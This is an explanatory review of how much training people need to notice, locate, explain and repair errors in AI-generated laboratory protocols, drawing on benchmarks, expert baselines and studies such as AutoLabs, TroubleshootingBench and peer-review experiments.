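# Expertise needed to catch errors in AI-generated laboratory protocols

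## What catching an error in a protocol involves

A laboratory protocol is a written procedure for an experiment. It lists the materials, amounts, settings (such as temperatures and waiting times) and steps in order, so that someone who did not design the experiment can carry it out. Scientists have usually taken protocols from published papers, suppliers' manuals, online collections or a colleague's notebook. They can now also ask a chatbot, which runs on a large language model (software that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own). An AI-generated protocol is one that a language model wrote wholly or mostly. It may read well and still be wrong, so someone has to find the faults before the work starts. How much training that person needs depends on the kind of fault and on what counts as finding it.

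### Why people ask chatbots for protocols

Saving time is the obvious reason to use AI for a protocol. Half of the 6,215 German researchers in the Max Planck Society's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025) said they used AI to speed up their work. Published protocols also seldom fit a new experiment unchanged, because the laboratory lacks a reagent, owns a different instrument or already has results that change the plan. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes such adaptation as routine work for a laboratory scientist, and a chatbot will attempt it in seconds.

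There is less data on protocols specifically. For *Beyond the Desk* (2026), Hou, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people who do hands-on laboratory or field research. Six used AI to brainstorm experimental protocols and two used it to check calculations. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which over 10% regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and more than 30% rated their trust in the suggestions at three or higher out of five. Use has probably grown since then. In a March 2026 poll for the Microbiology Society's *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI in their research, but only 63 people answered and the published results do not report protocol use separately.

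*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an AI agent that turns plain-language requests into protocols for automated laboratories. In tests on three simulated laboratories, the agent succeeded on the first attempt 97% of the time. These tests don't show how well the protocols would work with real materials.

How well a protocol is written is a poor guide to whether it is right. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran 178 real requests from scientists through nine models and had other language models grade the results out of ten. Communication averaged 7.33 and scientific accuracy 6.22. The absolute scores deserve little weight because the graders were language models, but all nine models scored lower on accuracy than on communication. A nuclear fusion scientist similarly told Hou and colleagues in an interview that ChatGPT's style "makes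 it sound like it is 100% correct" even when it is wrong.

### One protocol with three faults

Suppose a student needs 100 mL of 0.10 M hydrochloric acid (M is molar, or moles per liter) and has a bottle of 12 M stock. The acid will stop an enzyme reaction, and the student will then measure the sample's color. In the chatbot's protocol, the student combines 8.3 mL of stock with water to a final volume of 100 mL, adds the diluted acid to each sample, waits 30 minutes and reads the color.

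The 8.3 mL volume is ten times too large. In the dilution formula, C₁V₁ = C₂V₂, the stock's concentration times its volume equals the finished solution's concentration times its volume. The student therefore needs 0.10 × 100 ÷ 12, or 0.83 mL. Using 8.3 mL would make the acid about 1.0 M instead of 0.10 M. Finding this error takes arithmetic but no laboratory experience. A rough check would be enough, since going from 12 M to 0.10 M is a 120-fold dilution, and 100 mL divided by 120 is a little under 1 mL.

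The protocol also omits the instruction to add the acid to the water, never the water to the acid. Concentrated acid gives off heat as it mixes with water. A little water added to a lot of acid can boil and spatter, whereas the heat spreads out when acid is added slowly to plenty of water. A reviewer can't find this omission by calculation, because every sentence in the protocol could be true without the instruction. The reviewer needs safety training to know that it belongs there. Language models have had trouble with this kind of hazard too. When Zhou and colleagues asked 19 models, all since superseded, to identify hazards in realistic laboratory scenarios, the models averaged about 70% on the most common hazards but only 53% on hazards from improper operation.

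That leaves the 30-minute wait, which looks like any other waiting time. Suppose that in this assay the color starts to fade about ten minutes after the acid is added, and that everyone who runs the assay knows this but nobody has written it down. This is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and seldom record. Neither the dilution formula nor a safety course would give the student any reason to doubt the number. The chatbot is unlikely to catch the error either because, as Hou and colleagues point out, unwritten knowledge cannot be in the text that a model learns from. Sivakumar and colleagues found some support for this when they tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols. The models did comparatively badly on tasks that called for tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would think best. That finding rests on an informal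 reading of the failures, and no human scientists took the test for comparison.

The three faults also help separate three kinds of reader. A novice has little or no hands-on experience of the kind of work the protocol describes. A trainee, such as an advanced undergraduate or graduate student, is learning that work under supervision. An expert has done it independently and repeatedly. A doctorate in another field does not count, so a physics professor who has never run an enzyme assay is a novice here. The professor will almost certainly correct the 8.3 mL and may well know the rule about acid and water, but will have no more reason than a first-year student to question the 30 minutes.

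### Noticing, locating, explaining and repairing

Catching an error in a protocol can mean noticing that something is wrong, locating the faulty step, explaining why it is wrong, or repairing it without spoiling the rest of the protocol.

Even in the simple case of the acid, someone can notice an error without knowing where it is. A student who finds that the finished solution has a pH near 0, where 0.10 M acid should give about 1, has noticed a problem. The cause could be the volume, a mislabeled stock bottle or a badly calibrated meter, and the student has to go back through the steps to find out which. Faults that span several steps are harder to find, because an instruction may be sensible alone and still fail if an earlier step never set up what it needs. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained software to check short biological protocols and scored these abilities separately.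 The software flagged about 80% of the faulty protocols and 70% of the faulty steps. When a step depended on an object or condition that was missing at that point, the software both found the step and named the type of error only 49% of the time.

Explaining why a step is wrong matters partly because it protects sound protocols. There is often more than one valid way to run an experiment, so Shao and colleagues do not treat a difference from a reference protocol, or a missing optional detail, as an error in itself. A checker who has to give a reason is less likely to remove a step just because it is unfamiliar.

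Repairing an error takes more than identifying it. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took protocols that had passed quality checks, put one fault into each and asked language models to name the type of fault and fix it. When the fault was a deleted step, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the type correctly in nearly 80% of cases, but both scored only about 39 out of 100 for the repair. (The repair score gives half credit for partial fixes, so it is not the share of protocols repaired.) This makes sense for omissions, because someone can notice a missing step where the instruction about acid and water should be without knowing what it should say.

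A model can also do better at repairing an error than at naming it. On contradictions between distant steps, GPT-5.6 Sol named the error type in 48% of cases but scored 55 for repair. Similarly, a student might recalculate the acid volume and write down 0.83 mL without working out that the chatbot had misplaced a decimal point. People may show a different pattern from machines, but these results suggest that a score on one of the four acts can't be used as a measure of the others.

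How many of the four a person needs depends on who else is around. A student who merely notices that 8.3 mL seems like a lot can prevent the mistake by stopping to ask the instructor. Someone working alone has to do everything up to and including the repair.

### Accepting what the chatbot wrote

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, while appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is narrower than over-reliance. It is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own knowledge or other evidence should have led one to reject it. Suppose a chatbot tells a student to measure out 8.3 mL when the correct volume is 0.83 mL. A student who cannot do dilution calculations and follows the instruction has over-relied on the chatbot. A student who calculates 0.83 mL but assumes the chatbot is right also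 shows automation bias. The distinction matters for training because teaching the formula helps only the first student.

In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025), 50 undergraduates worked on 14 programming problems with suggestions from an AI assistant, eight of them correct and six deliberately wrong. Students who rated their own programming knowledge higher relied on the assistant more appropriately overall (a correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match). They rejected fewer good suggestions (a correlation of −0.44), but neither self-rated knowledge nor any other trait measured beforehand correlated significantly with accepting bad ones. With only 50 students, the study could easily have missed a modest link, and programming differs from laboratory work. Still, the results are weaker evidence that subject knowledge protects people from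 bad advice than the overall correlation suggests.

### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

The programming experiment shows why a checker needs two scores. The hit rate is the share of errors that the checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound steps, or sound protocols, that the checker flags. Neither score means much alone, because a checker who flags everything has a perfect hit rate but is no help in finding the errors.

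For comparison, Shao and colleagues tested an adapted version of Med-PRM, a checker originally built for medical reasoning. It flagged 99.9% of the faulty protocols and 99.8% of the sound ones, which means it missed about one of the 1,304 faulty protocols and passed only about three of the 1,345 sound ones. F1, a standard measure that combines the share of faulty protocols caught with the share of flags that are correct, can hide this problem. Med-PRM scored higher on it than several checkers that could actually tell good protocols from bad. Accuracy can also mislead, by making a checker that flags too little look good. Most steps in the test set were sound, so a checker that never flagged any would have been right about 88.5% of them.

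Even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones when sound steps greatly outnumber faulty steps. VersaPRM, another program in the comparison, flagged 51% of faulty steps and 14% of sound ones, and about two thirds of its flags were false. Colleagues would soon ignore warnings from a human checker with that record.

A checker who catches most errors can still be likely to miss at least one when a protocol contains several. If a checker catches each error independently with probability h, the chance of catching all n errors is hⁿ. With h = 0.7 and n = 4, this is about 24%. The checker finds 2.8 of the four errors on average, but roughly three in four such protocols go to the bench with at least one error still in them. To have a 90% chance of catching all four, the checker would need a hit rate of about 97% on each.

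The formula hⁿ simplifies by assuming that catches are independent and that every error has the same hit rate. A student might have a 90% chance of catching the wrong volume, an 80% chance of catching the missing safety instruction and a 5% chance of doubting the waiting time. The average is 58%, and 0.58³ would suggest that the student catches all three about 20% of the time. Multiplying the actual chances gives under 4%. A single kind of error that the checker rarely notices greatly lowers the chance of catching everything, which is also the main argument for adding a second checker with different experience. Catches may also be correlated, for instance if a careful reader tends to find everything and a hurried one nothing. The chance of a clean protocol is then higher than hⁿ.

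### What kinds of study are available

The ideal study would give AI-generated protocols to novices, trainees and experts, then count the errors each group caught and missed, along with its false alarms. Few studies come close. It is hard to know how many errors there were to find. Researchers can get around this by planting known errors in a text. This makes the hit rate easy to calculate, but planted errors may not resemble the ones that chatbots make. Natural errors are more realistic, but their count is less certain because it includes only those that an earlier expert spotted. Li and colleagues used both kinds, adding 259 cases from protocols that student teams had written for iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, and that specialists then corrected.

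| Kind of study | What it can measure | How directly it bears on the question |
|---|---|---|
| People correct AI-generated protocols | Which faults people of different backgrounds find and fix | Most direct |
| Scientists search protocols for planted errors | Hit rate, and false-alarm rate if sound protocols are included | Close, though people usually made the errors |
| Students judge chatbot answers in laboratory courses | Whether learners notice wrong answers | Close for students, but the answers are often not protocols |
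| Beginners do laboratory work with a chatbot's help | Whether the work succeeds | Partial: success does not show who caught what |
| Doctors or programmers receive deliberately wrong AI advice | Over-reliance at different levels of experience | By analogy |
| Surveys and interviews | Use and trust | Background only |
| Software checks protocols | How hard different errors are for machines | Background only |

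Classroom studies differ in what they can show because some cover only the pre-lab (the reading, questions or planning that students complete before a laboratory session), while others also have students carry out the procedure. In *Supporting Undergraduate Students' Learning in Practical Chemistry Courses through AI-Supported Experimental Design*, students designed a laboratory manual with AI and then put it into practice. Running the procedure can expose a fault that everyone missed on paper, but by then the fault has wasted materials and perhaps put someone at risk.

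Medicine has the most developed experiments on wrong AI advice, and useful ways to grade them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls a claim "demonstrated" only if at least one randomized or prospective study with a proper comparison group supports it. A claim that rests on a single study, or on a design that leaves other explanations possible, is a "signal", and a plausible but untested claim is a "hypothesis". The review also leaves out studies that test software without clinicians, because they cannot show what happens when people use it. By the same standard, even excellent results for an automated protocol checker would be little help in predicting whether a student will question the 30-minute wait.

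## Scientists and non-specialists correcting AI-written procedures

Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026), at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, provide the most direct comparison of specialists and non-specialists in *AutoLabs*. They tested a system that turns a plain-language description of a chemistry experiment into a protocol for a liquid-handling robot, which dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals in rows of small vials. They ran the system without human help, then with help from data scientists and software engineers, and finally with help from an engineer who knew the robot well. The engineer's help improved most of the protocols, while the non-specialists' help made some of them worse. However, the non-specialists were told not to volunteer corrections, so these results are weaker evidence about who can spot errors than they appear to be.

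### Five experiments and two scores

The researchers wrote a reference protocol for each of the five experiments. The first was simple, with 6 steps for preparing eight calibration samples with known amounts of naphthalene in methanol. The second had 11 steps and called for electrolyte solutions made from three salts. The third had 17 steps and called for a set of reactions on a single plate of vials. In the fourth, which had 21 steps, the robot had to make esters from acids and alcohols, then dilute samples into a second set of vials. The fifth had 15 steps and repeated some of the ester reactions at six reaction times, from 15 to 150 minutes, so the robot also had to track when each vial was due to move.

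They scored the steps with F1, the measure that Shao and colleagues applied to checking software. Here it is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of generated steps that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference steps that are in the generated protocol). If an AI-generated protocol has 18 steps and 15 of them match steps in a 17-step reference, precision is 83%, recall is 88%, and F1 is 0.86.

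F1 ignores how much of each chemical goes into each vial, so the researchers also calculated a normalized error for the amounts:

nRMSE = √(average of (generated amount − reference amount)²) ÷ (largest reference amount − smallest reference amount)

The average covers every chemical in every vial, and a perfect protocol scores zero. Dividing by the range makes it possible to compare experiments that use very different quantities.

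Both scores can hide serious faults. F1 gives credit for a step that sets the stirring speed on the correct plate, even if the speed is set to zero. The normalized error is averaged over all the amounts, which can hide a large mistake in one of them. If a protocol has 24 amounts spanning a range of 500 µL and one is wrong by 100 µL, the score is about 0.04, which looks excellent even though the sample in that vial may be useless.

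### Four recurring errors

Panapitiya and colleagues found four kinds of error that kept coming back:

- unnecessary extra steps for adding solvent, which are inefficient but do not make the result wrong
- wrong volumes when a stock solution was already diluted or the description gave a percentage
- missing processing steps, such as heating, stirring or capping the vials
- units that did not match those in the reference

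The electrolyte experiment shows how the volume errors arose. In the description, ethylene carbonate was supplied as a 1% solution in another solvent. A 500 µL sample with 0.2% ethylene carbonate needs 1 µL of it, and therefore 100 µL of the 1% stock. The weaker models treated the stock as pure ethylene carbonate, which would lead to a protocol with only 1 µL of stock, a hundredth of the right amount. A careful reader with no chemistry training could find this mistake by arithmetic, as in the earlier hydrochloric acid example.

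Missing processing steps are harder for a non-specialist to find. The AI-generated protocols almost always included cooling to 25 °C after the reaction when the description asked for it, but about half left it out when the description didn't. A reader who only compared such a protocol with the description wouldn't notice the omission, because the description didn't mention cooling either.

### Results with and without human help

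In the fully automatic mode, a script gave the system the description of the experiment and answered every question with "Please use your best judgment and proceed." The researchers used this mode to compare 20 configurations, running each ten times. The configurations used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, the second of which was trained to reason through problems in steps. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini cut the error in chemical amounts by 75% when one agent did all the work and by 83% when several specialized agents shared it. The best configuration had a normalized error of about 0.03.

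Three data scientists or software engineers then each worked with the system on all five experiments. They could answer its questions but were told not to correct its mistakes unprompted. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, their protocols were less accurate than those from the automatic mode. Panapitiya and colleagues attribute this to unclear answers. The system asks users to confirm details such as the purity of a chemical or the concentration of a solution, and someone who doesn't know may supply a worse value than the model would have chosen.

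The third mode had a single user, a systems engineer with long experience of running experiments on this robot. The engineer's job was to make the protocol as accurate as possible by answering questions and correcting any errors in the procedure or calculations. In most experiments, both scores were better than in the other two modes, but some errors remained.

| Experiment | Steps in reference | Problems the expert reported | Errors listed as missed |
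|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration samples | 6 | None | None |
| Electrolyte solutions | 11 | System kept adding one salt in several steps, despite repeated requests | None |
| Reactions on one plate | 17 | Density missing from the calculations (fixed); cooling and stirring included only sometimes | Missing stir rates |
| Esters, two sets of vials | 21 | A solid not added first (fixed) | Caps and stir rates not assigned to the correct plates |
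| Timed ester reactions | 15 | A delay that made the timers useless (fixed); missing mixing and cooling | A stir rate of zero; a superfluous delay |

Experience helped the expert catch a missing density correction. The system had converted amounts to volumes without accounting for each liquid's density, and had noted this in its output table. The expert saw the note and asked for a recalculation, and thought a non-expert might have overlooked it.

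Most of the missed errors involved stirring, caps or delays. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that an expert concentrating on the chemicals can easily overlook such details, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Their two accounts of the sessions are also hard to reconcile. The expert's own assessment mentions that stirring or mixing was left out in the third and fifth experiments, yet the researchers list stirring errors in both among those the expert missed. Perhaps the expert noticed only some of these errors, or noticed them only when looking back.

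The robot's software did little to catch these errors. All five of the expert's protocols loaded successfully and ran in a simulation in which the robot's arms don't move. Such a simulation can only confirm that the robot will accept a command, so it can't show that a reaction needed stirring. The researchers physically carried out only the first two experiments.

### How much the comparison can show

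The non-specialists may have noticed many errors and kept quiet about them, as instructed. Their results therefore show whether their answers improved the protocols, but almost nothing about what share of the errors they noticed. The expert knew more and was also allowed to make corrections, so the study cannot separate the effects of knowledge and permission.

Results from one expert also can't show what experts in general miss, since that person's habits could explain all the oversights about stirring. This expert specialized in the robot and the procedures that run on it. A synthetic chemist who had never used the robot might have checked the reactions more closely but known less about which plates needed caps.

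Some of the differences in F1 may also reflect harmless choices. In the third experiment, the AI-generated protocols added water and ammonia after the other chemicals, while the reference added them first, and both orders are valid. When the researchers changed the reference to match, the average correlation between the two orders rose from 0.61 to 0.93. F1 does not depend on order, but it is lower when a protocol adds water in two portions instead of one. A lower F1 for the non-specialists therefore does not prove that their protocols would have failed.

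The models are also old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes with quantities. In *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 models judged isolated quantities correctly 93.8–98.4% of the time but still made errors when judging whole synthesis plans. If protocol writing has improved in the same way, errors that a careful non-specialist can catch by arithmetic are becoming rarer, and a larger share of the remaining errors will take knowledge of the experiment to catch.

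Perhaps the most useful result is the expert's conclusion that the system's reliability depended heavily on how complete and detailed the user's request was. The figures on cooling support this. A specialist who knows that a plate has to cool can ask for that step in the original request, so nobody has to notice later that it is missing.

### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

Experts also overlook errors in ordinary text, even when they know the subject very well. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge AI answers to questions about the scientists' own papers.

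In the first phase, two scientists wrote 68 questions and commented on the answers. They and a language-model developer then labeled the errors separately. They produced 49 distinct labels, of which both sides used 20, only the developer used 14 and only the scientists used 15. One answer described the testing of a microphone array before deployment. The developer noted that it lacked detail and crucial information. The scientist specified that it left out the main early test, which had produced most of the lessons for improving the array. The researchers used these labels and later interviews to build a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories, such as incorrect answers, incomplete answers and failures to combine information from several sources.

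Ten more scientists, all recruited through NASA and with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then tried the schema. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first criticized the answers freely, then reviewed them again with a checklist of 34 questions based on the schema.

On the free reading, all ten scientists noticed places where the AI had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed wrong details. Only one noticed invented citation information, such as false author names or page numbers, but eight found such errors with the checklist. The scientists could have recognized a false reference in their own field more easily than almost anyone, but only one had set out to check the citations. The other nine needed a reason to check more than they needed more subject knowledge, and the same may be true of the robot expert who missed the stir rates.

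The checklist may have helped less than the increase from one to eight suggests. Everyone used it on a second reading, which might have turned up new errors even without it. Participants also found the checklist tiring. Nobody established how many errors the answers contained in total, so the share caught in either reading is unknown. The answers came from Mixtral, a small model now far behind the best, so current systems probably make fewer errors of this kind.

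Only nine of the 188 questions across both phases asked how someone had carried out a study, which is the closest the experiment came to protocols. Among the errors in those answers, 44% were omissions, the highest share for any type of question. One answer about checking the microphones correctly named four measurements but left out calibration settings, equipment and test conditions, so a reader couldn't use it to repeat the work. Nine questions are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the missing steps in the robot protocols.

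### Chemists and language models as graders

An older comparison shows how much fluent writing can influence a judge who lacks the relevant knowledge. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) introduced ChemCrow, a system that gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools for tasks such as planning syntheses and looking up safety information. The paper compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 chemistry tasks. Four expert chemists graded the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness, and GPT-4 also graded them.

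*A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports that the chemists strongly preferred the tool-using ChemCrow, scoring it 9.24 out of 10 against 4.79 for GPT-4 alone. The model grader rated GPT-4 alone higher, although its more fluent and seemingly more complete answers contained false chemistry. The chemists also rated GPT-4 alone higher on some easy tasks, such as making paracetamol, where it could draw on procedures from its training data.

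This was good evidence in 2024 that judging a synthesis takes chemical knowledge. It is weaker evidence of how much knowledge is needed, because no students or scientists from other fields graded the same answers, and a language model is a poor substitute for a human novice. The grades also don't measure how many errors the chemists missed.

Model graders have since come much closer to experts. Li and colleagues asked eight biology specialists to check the scores language models had given on laboratory-protocol tasks. Two specialists graded each sampled response without seeing the other scores, and on every task the specialists' overall score was within two percentage points of the models'. Overall scores can be close even when graders disagree about individual protocols, because scores that are too high can offset scores that are too low. In an example from *LeMat-Synth* (2025), a model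 extracted the wrong crystal-growing method from a paper. One model grader missed the error and gave a score of 4.9, while another caught it and gave 2.5, partly because it also marked down material that was not clearly wrong.

Matching the experts is also a fairly low standard when they disagree with each other. Three experts rated 72 AI-written research ideas for *InsightPro* (2026), and their scores had an average correlation of only 0.57. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra agreed with them about as well, at 0.59. Both the experts and the models agreed least on soundness, the quality closest to correctness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports similar agreement for a test of scientific prediction. Two experts' scores for individual answers had a correlation of 0.65, and a model grader's correlations with them were 0.59 and 0.72. A laboratory that relies on one expert's overall impression of a protocol might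 therefore have received a different verdict from another expert.

### High ratings for flawed procedures

Experienced reviewers can give top marks to a procedure that has obvious faults. In *When ChatGPT Writes Your Research Proposal*, Eymann, Lachmann and Czernochowski (2025) gave ten graduate students in cognitive science a made-up finding that introverts and extroverts preferred different pizza toppings and music, and asked them to propose an experiment to test whether diet or personality explained the taste in music. ChatGPT-4 produced five proposals for the same task. Two psychologists, each with more than 12 years' experience of conducting and evaluating experiments, rated all 15 proposals without knowing that AI had written any of them.

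The two psychologists each scored the experiment's validity out of five, for a combined maximum of ten. The median score was 10 for ChatGPT and 7.5 for the students. Yet one of ChatGPT's procedures called for a blood sample at the start and never used it. Another was a blind taste test of pizza toppings, although people would easily recognize the toppings by taste. Eymann and colleagues regard these as relatively minor inconsistencies and suggest that the polished language and amount of detail may have disguised them.

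The wasted blood sample seems more than a minor flaw, since anyone running the experiment would have to put needles into people for no reason. But the raters were answering general questions about whether the experiment was valid, original and meaningful, not listing errors, and they could have noticed a flaw and still thought the design better than a student's. The study's sample was also small, and the task was a short psychology outline rather than a protocol with volumes and temperatures. The study suggests that designs with visible faults can still get high ratings, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's procedures were more correct than the students'.

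A rating that combines several qualities can hide poor technical accuracy. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025) describes protocols that AI wrote from videos of ten laboratory procedures. Human raters gave them an average of 4.1 out of 5 for completeness, technical accuracy, logical flow, safety instructions and formatting. If the five qualities counted equally, a protocol that scored 1 for technical accuracy and 5 for everything else would average 4.2. The protocols may have been very accurate, but the combined score can't establish that.

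Ratings of research plans raise similar doubts. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had four faculty members or senior postdocs rate 32 one-page plans. The AI-written plans averaged 3.51 out of 5 and the human-written ones 3.52. The reviewers sometimes cited irrelevant or nonsensical methods as their reason for thinking a plan was AI-written, so at least some of them had noticed faults that barely affected the averages. Two newer language models rated the AI-written plans about one point higher than the human-written ones. Nobody carried out the plans, so it is unclear whether the reviewers' or the models' ratings were more accurate.

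*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) tested research ideas rather than laboratory procedures, by having 43 researchers each carry out an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Reviewers' scores fell significantly more after execution for the AI-generated ideas than for the human ones, including on expected effectiveness. The reviewers had apparently overrated the AI-generated ideas on paper. Reviewers might judge protocols more accurately, since they can check many of the details against a manual or by calculation, but only if they do check them.

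### Junior and senior reviewers

No published study appears to have given the same AI-written protocol to junior and senior scientists and compared the errors they found. The six reviewers in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) ranged from PhD students to early-career faculty, but each rated five plans from their own area for novelty, feasibility and interest, and the results combine everyone's scores. Even separate scores for each reviewer would not have isolated the effect of seniority, because the plans came from different fields.

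The psychologists who overlooked the unused blood sample and the NASA scientists who didn't check citations all had at least ten years' experience, so long experience doesn't guarantee that a reader will catch an error. Because nobody with less experience read the same texts, we can't tell how much experience helped.

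## How many planted errors trained scientists find

The studies in which psychologists and NASA scientists overlooked faults in AI-written text never established how many faults there were. Tests with planted errors start from a known number, so they can measure the share that experts find, which an average rating doesn't show. Experts usually find or explain well under half of the planted errors, except on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

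### Explaining a failed experiment

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduced TroubleshootingBench, a test of the tacit knowledge behind laboratory protocols. OpenAI uses the test to check whether its models could help people do dangerous biology, and needed scores from human experts for comparison.

Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out protocols they had used in the lab themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly so nobody could find the answers online. They then wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question introduced a subtle or realistic mistake in carrying out the work, such as a poor technique for homogenizing a sample (breaking it up into an even mixture), and described the resulting failure. After other experts reviewed the material,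 there were 52 protocols and 156 questions.

Twelve PhD experts who had not written the questions then took the test. The 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, so roughly four in five of them scored at or below that. OpenAI gives no average. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on one or two individuals near the top, so another dozen experts could easily have produced a figure several points higher or lower.

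These experts knew that the experiment had failed and what the failure looked like, and they had to work out the cause and the remedy. In the enzyme assay from earlier, the equivalent would be asking an expert why the color came out much paler than expected. The pale color could lead the expert to suspect that it had faded during the 30-minute wait. Someone checking the protocol before the experiment would not have that clue.

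In another respect, the test is harder than checking a protocol. A pale color could also mean that the enzyme had lost its activity, and an expert who chose that explanation would get no credit. Someone checking a protocol can flag the waiting time and ask a colleague. The 36.4% therefore measures explaining and repairing errors, not noticing them. The same experts would probably notice more than 36.4% of the gross errors in a protocol, and a smaller share of the errors that look like normal steps.

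### How newer models score on the same questions

In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored below the 36.4% mark, including o3, its best at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 48.44% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra refused some questions for safety reasons, and its score rises to 63.46% if every refusal counts as a success. The difference implies that it refused about 15% of the questions and got about 57% of the others right.

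OpenAI believes the test may be approaching saturation, the point at which it can no longer separate good models from better ones, and is considering retiring it, but OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) shows that the company was still using it in October. Saturation at 63% or less would be odd unless many of the remaining questions were flawed or had more than one defensible answer. If that explains the saturation, the human experts also lost marks for reasonable answers, and 36.4% understates what they knew. OpenAI does not give its reason, so this is only a possibility.

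### Published protocols with gross errors

ProtocolQA has a similar design but uses published protocols. It is part of *LAB-Bench*, a set of multiple-choice tests for biology research that Laurent, Janizek and colleagues at the nonprofit FutureHouse released in 2024. Each question presents a protocol with a step changed or removed, describes the disappointing result and offers several possible fixes. Biologists took the test as a human baseline, with internet search but no AI assistants, and chose the right fix about 80% of the time.

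OpenAI made the test harder by removing the answer options from 108 of the questions. The 19 PhD scientists it recruited, each with more than a year of wet-lab experience (hands-on work with liquids, cells or chemicals), had a median score of 42%. Different people took the multiple-choice version, which may explain part of the drop from 80%. But a list of possible fixes also shows the reader which steps to check, and a chatbot's protocol comes without one. The open-ended score is therefore the better guide to how well scientists catch errors in such protocols. It is low, given that OpenAI describes the errors as egregious and the protocols as common.

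However, a year in a laboratory doesn't make someone an expert on every protocol in the test. A scientist who spent that year growing yeast may never have purified a protein. OpenAI does not report whether it matched questions to each person's specialty, so some of these PhD scientists were probably novices at some of the procedures they had to fix.

OpenAI has also been inconsistent about this test's higher benchmark of 54%, calling it the "consensus expert baseline" in 2025 and the 80th percentile in 2026. Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as successes, which is below 54% either way and about level with the median expert.

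Astra beats the experts' mark on unpublished protocols but not on published ones. This is mostly because the experts' two marks are almost 18 points apart, while Astra's scores are only seven points apart. Different people set those marks, and if the 54% really was a consensus, it should be higher than most individuals' scores.

Another OpenAI test has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The experts' most common answer was right 80% of the time, while an individual at the 80th percentile scored 63% in OpenAI's 2025 account. A group's consensus can beat its better members when people make different mistakes, but if everyone shares the same misconception, voting only makes them more confident in it.

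### Virology and laboratory safety

Experts can score low even on questions in their own specialty. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros et al., 2025) gave experts questions from their own areas of virology and let them use the internet. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and the score at the 78th percentile was 30.8%. Astra scored 55.78%.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the experts look worse than they were. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A person gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right about 23% of the time (0.78⁶). Experts could therefore average 22.1% while judging most individual statements correctly.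 One wrong step may likewise be enough to ruin a protocol, but the score is a weak indication of how many problems an expert would notice in one.

LabSafety Bench, the test of hazard knowledge from the first section, also included human participants. Its first version, from 2024, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o outperformed them on multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety. In the later version, Zhou and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's best score on 632 text-only questions was 86.55%. Knowing which of four answers is safest is useful background for a checker, but it is very different from noticing that a protocol lacks a warning.

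Tests that count only correct answers can reward longer lists. In the open-ended part of the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored highest at identifying hazards in laboratory scenarios, with 67.85%. Zhou and colleagues suspected that its longer lists had helped, so they made every model name exactly 3, 5 or 10 hazards. GPT-4o and o3-mini then consistently beat it. People can gain from long lists in the same way, and few tests of planted errors include error-free texts or penalize false alarms.

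### Journal reviewers and faulty manuscripts

Medical journals have run the largest experiments of this kind on people. Reviewers read reports of clinical studies written by humans, so the errors don't reflect the way a chatbot makes mistakes. But the task was closer to checking a protocol than the troubleshooting tests are, because reviewers had to read a whole document and decide for themselves which parts were wrong, with no failed result to explain and no answers to choose from.

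For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ had already accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. On average, the reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to this number.

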